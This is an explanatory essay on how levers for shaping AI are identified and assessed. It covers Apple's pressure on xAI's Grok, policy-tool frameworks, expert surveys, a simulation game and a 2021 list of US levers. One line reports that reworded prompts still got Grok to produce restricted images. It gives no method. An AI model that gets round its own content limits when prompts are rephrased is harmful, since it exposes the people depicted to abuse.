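# Levers for shaping AI: how the options open to governments, AI companies and others are found and assessed

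## What a lever is and how one is assessed

Governments, artificial intelligence (AI) companies, courts, investors, employees and voters can all change how companies develop AI and how people use it. A government can ban a use of AI, an investor can withhold money, and a firm that rents out computing power can refuse a customer. Researchers in AI strategy, which studies what actions would make the development of AI go better, call such options affordances or levers. They try to work out which levers exist, who holds them and how much they accomplish. An actor is a person, company, agency, state or group whose decisions affect the development or use of AI. A lever is a tool an actor can use to change AI development, the conditions around it or another actor's decisions. People without a lever may still have a pathway to influence, which is a way of getting someone who holds one to use it,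 or to use it differently.

An episode from January 2026 shows an actor, a lever and a pathway. Users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, were making sexualised images of real women, and in some cases of minors, and sharing them on the social network X. Apple was an actor with a lever, because it controls which apps iPhone owners can get from its App Store. Three US senators had no power to remove an app, so their pathway was a letter asking Apple and Google to take down X and Grok, which Senator Ron Wyden's office published with *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*. The senators argued that inaction would undermine the companies' claim to the public and the courts that an app store is safer than downloading apps directly.

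Apple never removed X or Grok. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple told the senators that it had found both apps in breach of its rules and had demanded a plan for moderating content. It rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". It then judged that X had largely fixed its problems, but rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. A later version of Grok passed. Around the same time, xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted edits of real people and blocked image generation in some jurisdictions, though NBC News found that reworded prompts could still get round some limits.

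### Where the word affordance comes from

James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill", in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting. Knee height is lower for a child than for an adult, so the affordance depends on the sitter as well as the surface. Gibson also held that an affordance remains whether or not anyone needs or notices it. A postbox affords posting a letter even to someone with no letter to post, provided they can write and live somewhere with a postal service.

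Both ideas apply to politics. Apple's position as owner of the App Store let it remove Grok. Google had a similar option for its own store, but a newspaper had none. Apple also had this option before any senator wrote a letter.

Scholars of public policy later applied the word to policy instruments, meaning the laws, grants, evaluations and other devices governments use to pursue their aims. They hold that an instrument's effect depends on its design, its setting and the people it targets. For instance, a Swedish research funder used interim evaluations to push its centres of excellence towards more formal leadership and communication. The eminent scientists who ran the centres ignored this pressure because doing so had few consequences for them. The same kind of evaluation had a strong effect on programmes that also involved partners outside academia. Because a lever may work on one target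 and not on another, any judgement of it has to name the target.

In AI strategy, "affordance" has a more practical sense. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, credits Alex Gray with defining it as a possible action, or part of one, that someone could describe to an actor so that the actor would then do something similar. People look for affordances because they guess that some very good actions would suit the actors but would never occur to them. Katja Grace, commenting on the essay, gives the example of the 1975 Asilomar Conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. After it, people in other fields could think of holding something similar.

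An affordance is an action open to a particular actor, whether or not the actor has noticed it. This follows Gibson's usage. Grace talks as though people lack an affordance until they see someone else use it, but Gibson's usage is better for a search because it includes options nobody has noticed yet. A lever is the tool that makes the action possible. Apple's control of the App Store is a lever, and removing Grok, or threatening to, is an affordance it gives Apple.

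### Actors, decisions, levers and pathways

Almost everyone affects AI a little, so a useful map has to be selective. In the literature review *Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas reserves the term "key actor" for those whose decisions significantly shape the outcomes of advanced AI, either directly or by strongly affecting other such actors' decisions. He defines a "key decision" as a choice to use a lever in a way that directly affects those outcomes and is hard to reverse. Apple's handling of Grok doesn't meet that standard, because Apple could have restored the app the next day. Publishing the full contents of a powerful model comes much closer, because anyone could then copy it.

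For Maas, a lever can affect the outcome of AI development itself, the choices of other key actors, or what he calls strategic parameters. Strategic parameters are background features of the world that determine what sort of problem AI governance is, such as the pace of technical progress, the location of the leading developers and the laws already in force. For example, a developer acts on the outcome when it holds back a dangerous system, while a government that changes its visa rules for researchers acts on a parameter and may wait years to see a result.

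A pathway to influence, finally, is a way for other actors to persuade, induce or oblige a key actor to make a certain decision. Pathways overlap with levers that act on other people's choices. Maas, for example, lists regulation both as a lever of legislatures and as a pathway to shaping AI developers' decisions. One way to distinguish the two is to ask who takes the final action. The senators' letter was a pathway because only Apple could remove Grok from its store. A statute obliging app stores to remove such apps would be a lever of Congress. Lawmakers raised that prospect in November 2026, when they told Apple and other companies to crack down on apps that make nude images of people without consent or face congressional action (AppleInsider, *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple*, 2026).

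### Hood's four resources of government

An older scheme, from Hood's *Tools of Government* (1983), sorts levers by which of a government's four basic resources they draw on: nodality, authority, treasure or organisation. Nodality means having a central and visible place in networks of information, and many later writers call it information instead. Treasure is money and anything else a government can freely exchange. Hood also separated the tools a government uses to act on the world from those it uses to find out what is going on, so each resource has two uses.

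| Resource | To change what AI developers do | To learn what they are doing |
|---|---|---|
| Information (nodality) | Publish guidance on managing AI risks | Collect reports that developers and users volunteer |
| Authority | Require a licence, or ban a use | Order developers to report their safety tests |
| Money (treasure) | Fund safety research, or buy only systems that meet a standard | Pay people who find and report flaws |
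| Organisation | Run a public AI laboratory | Send government staff to test models |

The scheme is useful because people who think about policy often go straight to authority and forget the other three. It fits companies and other private actors less well. Apple, for example, has no legal authority over xAI, but it owns a channel that xAI wants to use and sets the terms of entry. An AI company that refuses to release a model or cuts off a customer likewise relies on ownership, contract and technical control, and doesn't need a legislature's approval. Employees are even harder to place. Maas lists strikes, walkouts and whistleblowing among the levers on AI companies, and these work by withholding labour or disclosing information the employer wants to keep private.

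Information has also spread beyond government. Margetts and John (2024) argue in *How rediscovering nodality can improve democratic governance in a digital world* that citizens have gained nodality on digital platforms and can use it to challenge the government's. With AI, the state can be at a greater disadvantage, because a developer knows what an unreleased model can do before any official does.

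Levers can be classified in ways other than Hood's. *Intellectual obsolescence and intellectual makeovers* (Hood, 2007) reviews two decades of research and distinguishes three main approaches, one of which counts forms of institution as tools in themselves. That approach suits AI companies fairly well. Maas's levers, for example, include incorporation as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a social mission against shareholders' returns.

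### Seven questions to ask of a lever

Many proposed levers are aimed at frontier models, the small class of general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and compute is easier to measure than capability, so some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount, called a compute threshold.

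There is no established standard for judging whether a lever is any good. Policy scholars compare instruments by the resources they need, how precisely they reach a target, the political risk they bring and the limits on what a state may force people to do. Stein-Perlman judges a plan by how much it improves important decisions compared with what would happen if nobody tried it. Maas gathers historical cases of levers that lasted, failed or gradually weakened. The questions below are a provisional set drawn from this literature, and the historical examples are from Maas's review.

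- Who can use the lever, and on what authority? Apple acted under its own store rules and needed nobody's permission.
- What does it act on? Apple's lever acts on distribution. Removing the app would have left the underlying model, and Grok's availability on the web, untouched.
- How fast does it work? Apple got changes within weeks. States spent nearly twenty years from 2004 negotiating a treaty on biodiversity in the high seas.
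- How do others evade it or answer it? The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned stationing weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and the Soviet Union developed a system that would send warheads on only part of an orbit.
- What does it cost, and who pays? The United States once treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes, and American firms could not sell it commercially even to close allies.
- Does it last, and can its holder undo it? By the late 1990s open-source software and European anger at American spying had helped to bring those encryption controls down. Controls on high-performance computers had trouble keeping up with the hardware.
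- What would have happened without it?

The last question is usually the hardest. Of 69 states that observers have at some time thought able to pursue nuclear weapons, ten acquired them and seven started programmes but gave them up. Maas calls this an imperfect but remarkably robust record, and attributes it to a mixture of norms, treaties, American pressure, export controls and domestic politics. We cannot tell from the totals how much each of these contributed. The Grok case is somewhat easier. Apple rejected particular versions and xAI then changed them, which is good evidence that Apple caused some of the change. But campaigners and lawmakers were also applying pressure at the time, and blocking a feature in selected jurisdictions looks like a response to national law at least as much as to an app store.

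### Availability and effectiveness

These questions concern a lever's availability and its effectiveness. A lever is available to an actor who has the legal authority or physical control needed to use it, as well as the capacity and the will. Its effectiveness is how far using it changes the outcome, compared with what would have happened anyway. A lever can score high on one and low on the other. For example, Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to follow a user around the internet, was available to almost anyone with a browser, but Maas lists it as a failure.

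To have a lever available, a government needs resources as well as legal authority. If a statute requires developers to report every training run above a compute threshold, the responsible agency still needs a way to detect unreported runs, specialists who can interpret the reports, and money for lawyers if a company refuses to comply. Lindvall and Teorell (2016), in *State Capacity as Power*, name much the same resources: finance, human capital and information. They define state capacity as the strength of the causal link between the policies a government adopts and the outcomes it intends. This measure is sensible for comparing states but too coarse for assessing a single lever. Because it infers capacity from results, it doesn't distinguish an agency with no inspectors, which needs a budget, from a well-staffed agency enforcing a poorly targeted rule, which needs a new rule.

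Other laws can also get in the way. In the late 2000s the United States wanted to help Pakistan safeguard its nuclear arsenal and had suitable locking devices for warheads. But American law forbade exporting them to a state outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the United States did not share them.

Outsiders most easily overlook whether the holder of a lever is willing to use it. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites a Tech Transparency Project investigation that put the two companies' combined revenue from such apps at $3.9 billion. Sherman campaigns against these apps, and the figure includes Grok, a general chatbot. Even so, a company that earns money from an app has a reason not to use its lever, and pressure from senators matters mainly because it gives the company a reason to use it.

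Apple's lever worked without Apple carrying out its threat. Let *p* be the probability, as the target sees it, that the holder will carry out the threat, *L* the target's loss if that happens, and *C* what the target would lose by complying. If compliance ends the threat, the target does better by complying whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. *L* was large for xAI, which stood to lose access to iPhone users. The senators had pointed out that Apple and Google quickly removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. That showed Apple sometimes removes apps for political reasons, so xAI had reason to put *p* above zero. Compliance also ended the threat, since Apple approved Grok once it was satisfied. Otherwise xAI would have gained nothing by complying.

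A count of past uses understates a lever's power, because a threat that succeeds every time never has to be carried out. The threat itself may also stay out of public view. Apple's warning was private, and became known through a letter that NBC News obtained. A threat also secures only the changes that the party making it checks for. xAI had to satisfy Apple's reviewers, but some prompts still got past the new limits. Sherman wrote that Apple and Google were still hosting Grok in December 2026, along with a network of more than 400 other apps that people could use to make sexual deepfakes.

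## Lists, surveys and simulation games used to find options

Levers that nobody has used yet are harder to find than ones like Apple's over Grok, which was obvious once Apple had used it. People in AI strategy have mostly looked for unused levers by writing inventories, surveying experts and running simulation games. An inventory shows that an option exists, a survey records what informed people think of it, and a game gives some idea of how other actors would respond. None of these methods measures how much a lever would change the outcome, so they are better for finding options than for choosing between them.

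### Inventories of actors and levers

The simplest inventories list what one kind of actor could do. *Affordances for AI labs* (2023), a page by Zach Stein-Perlman on the wiki of the research group AI Impacts, lists fourteen main kinds of action open to companies developing AI. Some are obvious, such as deploying a system, while others are easier to overlook, such as opening the company to an outside auditor or committing in advance to stop its own project and assist a rival's. The list also includes actions that could make matters worse, such as causing more investment in big AI projects, because it is meant to record what may matter, not to recommend anything. Stein-Perlman's *Affordances for states* (2023) lists eleven options for governments, ranging from regulation and nationalisation to attacks on companies or states abroad. Both lists can be checked in a few minutes, but their entries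 are too general to show how an option would be carried out. A minister who chose regulation, for example, would still have to work out whom to regulate and under what law.

Maas's review, *Advanced AI Governance*, is far more detailed. His list of actors goes as far back in the supply chain as Carl Zeiss, the German firm that makes lenses for the machines that print advanced chips. He sorts levers by who holds them. A developer can give its board authority to pause research, a court can review drastic government action on AI, and campaigners can bring class actions or organise boycotts. Maas estimates that he captured at best 70% of the work on many of these questions. He also includes entries for which he found no sources, to point out that little work exists on them.

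Other inventories start from goals. CSET's *Policy Playbook* (2023), by Corrigan, Flagg and Murdick, matches levers to three goals of American technology and security policy. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a think tank at Georgetown University. The playbook lists fifteen government levers. Nine of them act directly, and the table shows which goals the authors think each one fits best.

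| Direct lever | Example | Drive innovation | Impede adversaries | Promote safe deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition policy | Antitrust suits | Yes | | |
| Controls | Export controls, sanctions | | Yes | |
| Funding and investment | Research grants | Yes | | |
| Immigration policy | Visas | Yes | Yes | |
| Infrastructure | Public computing resources | Yes | | Yes |
| Procurement | Contract requirements, product bans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
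| Statutes, regulations and standards | Auditing and liability rules | | Yes | Yes |
| Taxes and trade | Tax credits, tariffs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Workforce development | Scholarships | Yes | | Yes |

The other six levers strengthen or steer these nine. They include building international coalitions, sharing information, and gathering intelligence on whether a policy is working.

Reading down a column can turn up options that an official would otherwise miss. Someone who wants safer AI will think of regulation, but the last column also lists procurement and taxes. The blank cells are less reliable, because the table leaves some real options unmarked. Competition policy has no mark for safe deployment, yet Maas suggests making sure that competition law lets AI companies cooperate on safety. Funding has no mark there either, though governments can pay for safety research. The table also doesn't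 show where the goals conflict. CSET points out in the text that export controls may slow an adversary but also raise tensions that hamper international work on safety standards.

Researchers can also find options by looking at the roles that governments have already assigned to different actors. MIT's *AI Governance Map* used a large language model to classify about 1,000 documents from a CSET collection. For each document, the model identified which types of actor proposed it, which have to comply with it, which enforce it and which monitor whether it works. Someone looking for gaps could then search for roles that few documents assign to any actor.

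Most of the documents in the collection come from the US federal government, so the map is a poor guide to the rest of the world and contains little about private rules such as Apple's. The researchers also warn that the language model tends to overestimate coverage when a document uses the language of governance. This is a particular problem in a search for gaps, because if the model finds a monitor where there is none, the map will hide that gap.

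### What the lists offer a cloud provider

Stein-Perlman, CSET and Maas give no separate list of levers for cloud providers, the firms that rent out computing power. This makes it harder to look up what such a firm could do about a customer who is training a dangerous model. Stein-Perlman's lists cover only AI companies and states, and CSET's levers all belong to governments. Maas names the largest cloud providers and gives their shares of the world market (32% for Amazon, 21% for Microsoft and 8% for Google), but his closest list is for the whole computing supply chain. Its entries include keeping account of stocks of chips, inspecting facilities and building limits into the chips themselves, and most of them suit a chip-maker better. Know-your-customer schemes, which require a supplier to check who its customers are, would suit a cloud provider well, but Maas puts them among the regimes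 that a legislature could create.

A better list starts from what the firm controls. A cloud provider, for example, decides who may open an account, how many chips each customer can rent and on what terms, and it measures usage for billing. It could therefore check customers' identities (know-your-customer checks), refuse or suspend some customers, require safety tests in its contracts, or alert a government when a customer's usage passes a compute threshold. It could do much of this without a new law. Someone who finds know-your-customer checks listed only under legislatures may wrongly conclude that the provider must wait for legislation.

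This list still leaves out a lot. It doesn't show whether a provider can tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one, since a bill records how much computing a customer used but not what it was for. It treats each provider separately, although a customer refused by one can go to another. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have 61% of the market on Maas's figures, would have more effect if they acted together, but that might raise problems under competition law. The label "cloud provider" also hides conflicts of interest. Google both rents out computing power and develops frontier models, so its cloud business may be asked to police its competitors or other parts of Google.

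Market shares in an inventory can also lead readers to take a proposal to the wrong company. Maas gives Intel 62% of the market for graphics chips and Nvidia 20%, probably because the figures include the chips in ordinary computers. But Nvidia has long dominated the market for the chips that developers use to train AI.

Inventories also tend to list options that someone has already used or written about. Maas compiled his from existing literature, and MIT's map can contain only what somebody has drafted. The large technology companies Maas lists are Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Amazon, and he has no entry for Apple or for app stores. Anyone relying on his review would have missed the lever that Apple used on Grok. However, Maas was mainly concerned with more advanced AI, and Grok's images were a different sort of problem.

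This bias does less harm than one might expect, because an option already familiar to some people may be new to those who could use it. For example, an AI company is unlikely to come up with a binding promise to share extraordinary profits with the public, but it could adopt one that somebody else has drafted.

### Asking experts

Once a list exists, researchers can ask experts which items are worth pursuing. Räuker and Aird did this for the think tank Rethink Priorities in October and November 2022, in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023). An intermediate goal is a state of affairs, such as a working system of audits, that people seek because it makes a final goal more likely. Räuker and Aird define it as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. They compare it to the goal of developing better or cheaper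 malaria vaccines in global health.

Räuker and Aird wrote to 229 people who they believed knew about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, which gives great weight to the distant future, and 107 replied. They asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and which other goals they would suggest. They also asked for each respondent's theory of victory, meaning the main plan by which humanity could manage very powerful AI and get good outcomes that last. They circulated the ratings separately, at first only to people who requested access.

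Asking about funding was sensible because it resembles a donor's decision. But respondents considered each goal separately, so they could favour all 53. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it took place just before ChatGPT's release. In a comment on the announcement, one of its authors conceded that later events had opened new opportunities for policy and that readers might notice odd omissions. The author still thought the survey was a good second-level introduction to the field.

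For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts about particular practices for companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In April and May 2023 they invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 took part. Respondents rated 50 statements about what the companies should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

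On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and only 4.6% disagreed. Risk assessments before deployment and tests for dangerous capabilities had the highest mean scores, at 1.9 each. The lowest means, all still positive, were for notifying other AI companies before deploying a powerful system (0.4), avoiding sudden jumps in the capabilities of deployed models (0.6) and scrutiny of one company by another (0.7).

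These results offer limited help to a company that can adopt only five of the fifty practices, because the statements were abstract and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing with them. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, but they call this "a feature, not a bug" because they think practices with broad support can become more concrete, then enter industry standards and finally law. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to find common ground.

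A survey may also hint at who would resist a lever when opinion is divided. Respondents from AI companies gave notifying a government before deployment a mean score of 0.5, compared with 1.5 among academics. This is weak evidence, because the survey had only 25 respondents from companies and 13 academics, and the difference is not statistically significant.

A survey has the same biases as the list it starts from. Schuett and colleagues took their statements from companies' current practices and plans, published proposals and conversations with experts. They then asked respondents what was missing and received 50 more suggested practices, as many as the survey had started with. Two respondents independently proposed a clause committing a company to merge with or assist another. AI Impacts had listed much the same option three months earlier, so comparing the survey with existing lists would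 have caught at least one omission.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked who should deal with which risks. In late 2025 they ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, the experts scored different types of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

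The experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. They agreed on this especially for misuse and AI system safety. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for most risks. The experts rated members of the public affected by AI among the most vulnerable but gave them only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Infrastructure providers, which include cloud firms, scored comparatively low on both measures.

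Cloud providers' low responsibility score could mislead someone looking for levers, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. Experts may have given these firms a low score because they think the firms shouldn't have to police their customers, even if they easily could. One respondent argued that "upstream" actors are the best place to intervene. By that reasoning, cloud providers deserve more attention, because they are further upstream than the developers who rent from them.

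The study gives little guidance on which actions would work. Experts estimated each risk twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address it. One risk was competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. The experts' mean estimate of the chance that this would cause a catastrophe by 2030 was about 17% under business as usual and 7% with the efforts. A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion.

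Saeri and colleagues gave the experts only a short description of the efforts, without saying what they would consist of, because they feared that more detail would anchor people on numbers with no clear meaning. They accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. The ten-point drop therefore shows some confidence among the experts that action would help, but it can't be credited to audits, licences or any other particular lever. Still, informed opinion may be the best evidence available for levers that nobody has tried, because there are no results to study.

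### Playing the options out

Surveys collect people's views on what actors ought to do, while simulation games have people play those actors and make choices as others work against them. One example is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe what they learned from running the game 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024.

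Most sessions had eight to twelve players, and the average session lasted between four and five hours. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years and works roughly as follows.

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of. It also divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which.
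3. The teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep some of them secret even afterwards.
4. The facilitator works out the results of all the actions together, using dice, personal judgement and each team's budget and military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

New AI products also create problems, such as disinformation, which the teams can tackle or ignore. The game builds towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

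Players found inventive ways to compete. In one example, the Chinese government bribed Chinese employees of Western AI firms for secrets. In another, Tencent recruited researchers through its popular video games. American companies quite often agreed to develop autonomous weapons in return for resources or favourable policies. In about a third of the more recent games, China moved against Taiwan mainly to gain an advantage in computing power.

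Players were much less inventive at governing AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that government teams struggled to devise effective regulation and usually reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation while companies were automating jobs on a large scale. Players rarely prioritized audits, even though companies often broke their promises in secret. No team delayed deploying its most advanced system because of imminent safety concerns.

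In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the option of delaying, and many of the players already knew about AI safety. The players lacked the will to delay, so putting delay on another list would have changed nothing. Real executives might be more careful than players who are trying to win a game and face no real danger. They would also have much more money at stake.

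It is hard to tell how much these results reflect the world rather than the game's rules. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, which partly explains why companies outpaced governments in most games. Similarly, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that nationalisation is harder in the United States than in China, but the rules build in this difference. An American team that tries to nationalise a company may have to pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or the courts.

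The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions, judged the players' actions and drew the lessons. They had completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied partly on memory. Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games and was later first author of the Delphi study, had each of them write down conclusions separately before comparing them. This makes it less likely that one person's impressions dominated, but it can't remove assumptions that all three share.

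The choice of teams also affects which options the game reveals. In early versions, the designers tried adding actors who neither did advanced AI research nor had the power to regulate it. These actors had few moves and seldom affected the outcome. They may have little influence in the real world too, or a game about a race may just give them little to do. Either way, the standard game has no team for an app store, an investor or a court, so it is unlikely to reveal what they could do.

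Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, however, and specialists in policy games treat games meant to find new options as a separate type. Its shortage of new policies is therefore weak evidence against using games to search for options. Games can also show how others respond to a move, which a list entry such as "sign a treaty to slow down" leaves out. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. The players themselves chose to defect, but the designers set the rule that defection was harder if players had put more work into verification, meaning ways of checking that others are keeping their promises.

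In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" that reflects research on governing frontier AI and gives players something closer to a list of options. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games with the policy tree out of their analysis, so their results don't show whether such a list helps players govern better.

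## A 2021 list of ten US government levers, compared with events

*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) lists ten levers that the US government could use to shape AI for the sake of national security, ranked by how likely the government was to use them. Most inventories don't estimate how likely anyone is to use each option, so later events can't show whether those inventories were any good. The paper was published in March 2021 by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. ChatGPT came out twenty months later, and the government has had many more reasons to care about AI since the paper was published.

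### How Fischer and colleagues made the list

They started with levers they knew from earlier research and asked experts on strategic technologies for more. They didn't search systematically, and they warned that the list was incomplete. For each lever they described the legal basis, who decides on its use, whom it affects, how the government had used it before and what using it on AI would cost. They ranked the levers by their own judgement, based largely on how well officials could justify each one on security grounds.

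Fischer and colleagues considered three things the government might want: AI for its own defence and intelligence agencies, a stronger domestic industry, and better information about AI research. It might also want to deny any of these to a rival. They expected many of the levers, which dated from the Cold War, to fit AI badly because private companies led the field, the leading countries depended on one another for trade, and researchers published new results almost at once.

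The list included only levers that met four conditions. A lever had to act mainly on people and organisations in the United States, which ruled out diplomacy and spying. Visa rules and export controls stayed in because they restrict whom American firms can hire and sell to. A lever also had to rest on a law or explicit regulation, so informal pressure didn't count. It had to be direct, which excluded tax incentives. Finally, it had to rest on existing legislation, even if that was written for other industries.

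| Lever, in ranked order | 2021 rating | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal research funding | In use; more likely | Congress passed large subsidies for chips in 2022; officials later took company shares in return for funding |
| Foreign investment restrictions | In use; more likely | Reviews continued, and the government added limits on American investment in Chinese AI |
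| Export controls | In use; more likely | New controls covered advanced chips from 2022 and some AI models in 2026 |
| Visa vetting | In limited use; more plausible | Limits on some Chinese researchers continued; a threat of mass revocations in 2025 gave way to a softer line |
| Expanded visa pathways | Major reform unlikely; small changes depend on the administration | President Biden eased some rules; President Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions |
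| Secrecy orders on patents | Perhaps in isolated use; wide use highly unlikely | Unknown, because the orders are secret |
| Prepublication screening | Unlikely without a substantial rise in security concern | Officials reportedly asked companies to pause AI research on code-breaking |
| Defense Production Act | Unlikely without a substantial rise in security concern | President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report to the government; President Trump revoked the order in 2025 |
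| Antitrust enforcement | Unlikely where security is the direct motive | Large cases went ahead, mostly on ordinary competition grounds |
| "Born secret" doctrine | Very unlikely without a substantial rise in security concern | Congress had passed no equivalent for AI |

### Funding, investment and visas

More federal funding was a safe forecast, because the government was already increasing it. But funding doesn't always give the government much influence. The National Science Foundation leaves its grantees responsible for how they do the work, whereas managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, help steer projects and check them against milestones. The government also matters less as a funder than it once did. Fischer and colleagues put its share of American research spending at 65% in 1960 and 24% in 2016. By their figures, it was spending $1.5 billion a year on semiconductor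 research, while American chip companies spent $38.7 billion in 2018.

Congress raised the sums considerably in August 2022 with the CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside about $39 billion to subsidise chip factories and $11 billion for research. The forecast was right about the direction, but the money came from a new law, and the list had excluded levers that needed new laws.

Investment restrictions also grew, as predicted. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies and can advise the president to block them. A 2018 law let it also review some minority stakes, such as those that come with a board seat or access to private technical information. In 2023, CFIUS reportedly made a fund owned by Saudi Aramco sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip start-up backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI.

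Fischer and colleagues left out restrictions on American investment abroad. In August 2023 President Biden used a 1977 emergency-powers law to order limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing companies. In October 2026 the Treasury moved to widen curbs on deals in China and Russia, as Stan (2026) reported in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*. These limits act directly and formally on Americans, and the first ones rested on a law that already existed. They met all four conditions for inclusion, so leaving them out was an oversight.

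Export controls also expanded to advanced chips in October 2022 and to AI models in June 2026. Anthropic responded to the second expansion by disabling two models for all customers (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

Visa vetting was in limited use in 2021. Consular officers had a list of sensitive fields, an old leaked version of which included AI and neural networks. They could refuse a visa if they had reasonable grounds to think the applicant would take controlled technology out of the country. President Trump had barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers in May 2020, and President Biden kept that rule. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. By August Trump was saying the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Trade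 talks with China were under way, and the government seems to have treated student visas as something to bargain with. Fischer and colleagues had considered vetting only as a way to keep knowledge from a rival.

Their forecast for expanding visa pathways was one of the most accurate on the list. They thought major reform was unlikely and expected smaller changes to depend on who was president. In 2022 the Biden administration made it easier for scientists to qualify for a visa for people of extraordinary ability. The same year Congress dropped a plan to exempt people with science doctorates from the limits on green cards. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire foreign staff.

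### Secrecy and code-breaking

Three of the ten levers restrict what researchers may disclose. The narrowest is the secrecy order, which stops an inventor from revealing the contents of a patent application. In 2020 there were 5,915 orders in force, only 21 of them on private inventors. Outsiders can't tell whether any cover AI, so they can't properly check this forecast.

Fischer and colleagues expected secrecy orders to matter little because AI researchers posted their work online before anyone could block a patent. That expectation has held up, but for a different reason. Leading developers have since become much more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, for example, it withheld the model's size and training method. Secrecy orders are still no more useful, because a company that keeps a method to itself has no patent application to block.

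Prepublication screening is broader. A government body reads draft papers and asks authors to change or withhold anything dangerous. The main precedent is in cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, began trying to restrict academics' work in the field in the 1970s. In 1977 it told a National Science Foundation official that federal law gave it exclusive control over cryptography research. He challenged this, and the NSA settled for reviewing grant proposals. That summer an NSA employee warned the organisers of a conference that papers on encryption could break the law, but the conference went ahead. A voluntary system followed in the 1980s. The NSA made few requests under it, but sometimes asked scientists to withhold results.

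Nearly fifty years later, the closest thing to screening of AI research also concerned cryptography. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all three did, but International Business Times' *AI Found Weaknesses In Encryption Protecting Data* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, said they had.

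The NSA was also considering longer-lasting measures, according to two people familiar with the matter (Geo News, 2026, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*). It might require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users of AI could discover about encryption, and get priority access to important findings. It wasn't clear whether any of this would be compulsory. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The underlying discoveries are not in dispute, since OpenAI and Anthropic announced jointly that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat.

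A request to pause comes earlier than screening, which begins only once someone has written a paper. Priority access to findings would be much closer to what Fischer and colleagues meant. They thought screening was impractical for AI because there were too many researchers, who disagreed about the danger and were used to publishing freely. They made an exception for "highly specific subfields", and code-breaking with frontier models is one. Few organisations can do it, and the companies had told the government about their progress. The academics of 1977 had no similar reason to cooperate, and their universities were willing to defend their right to publish.

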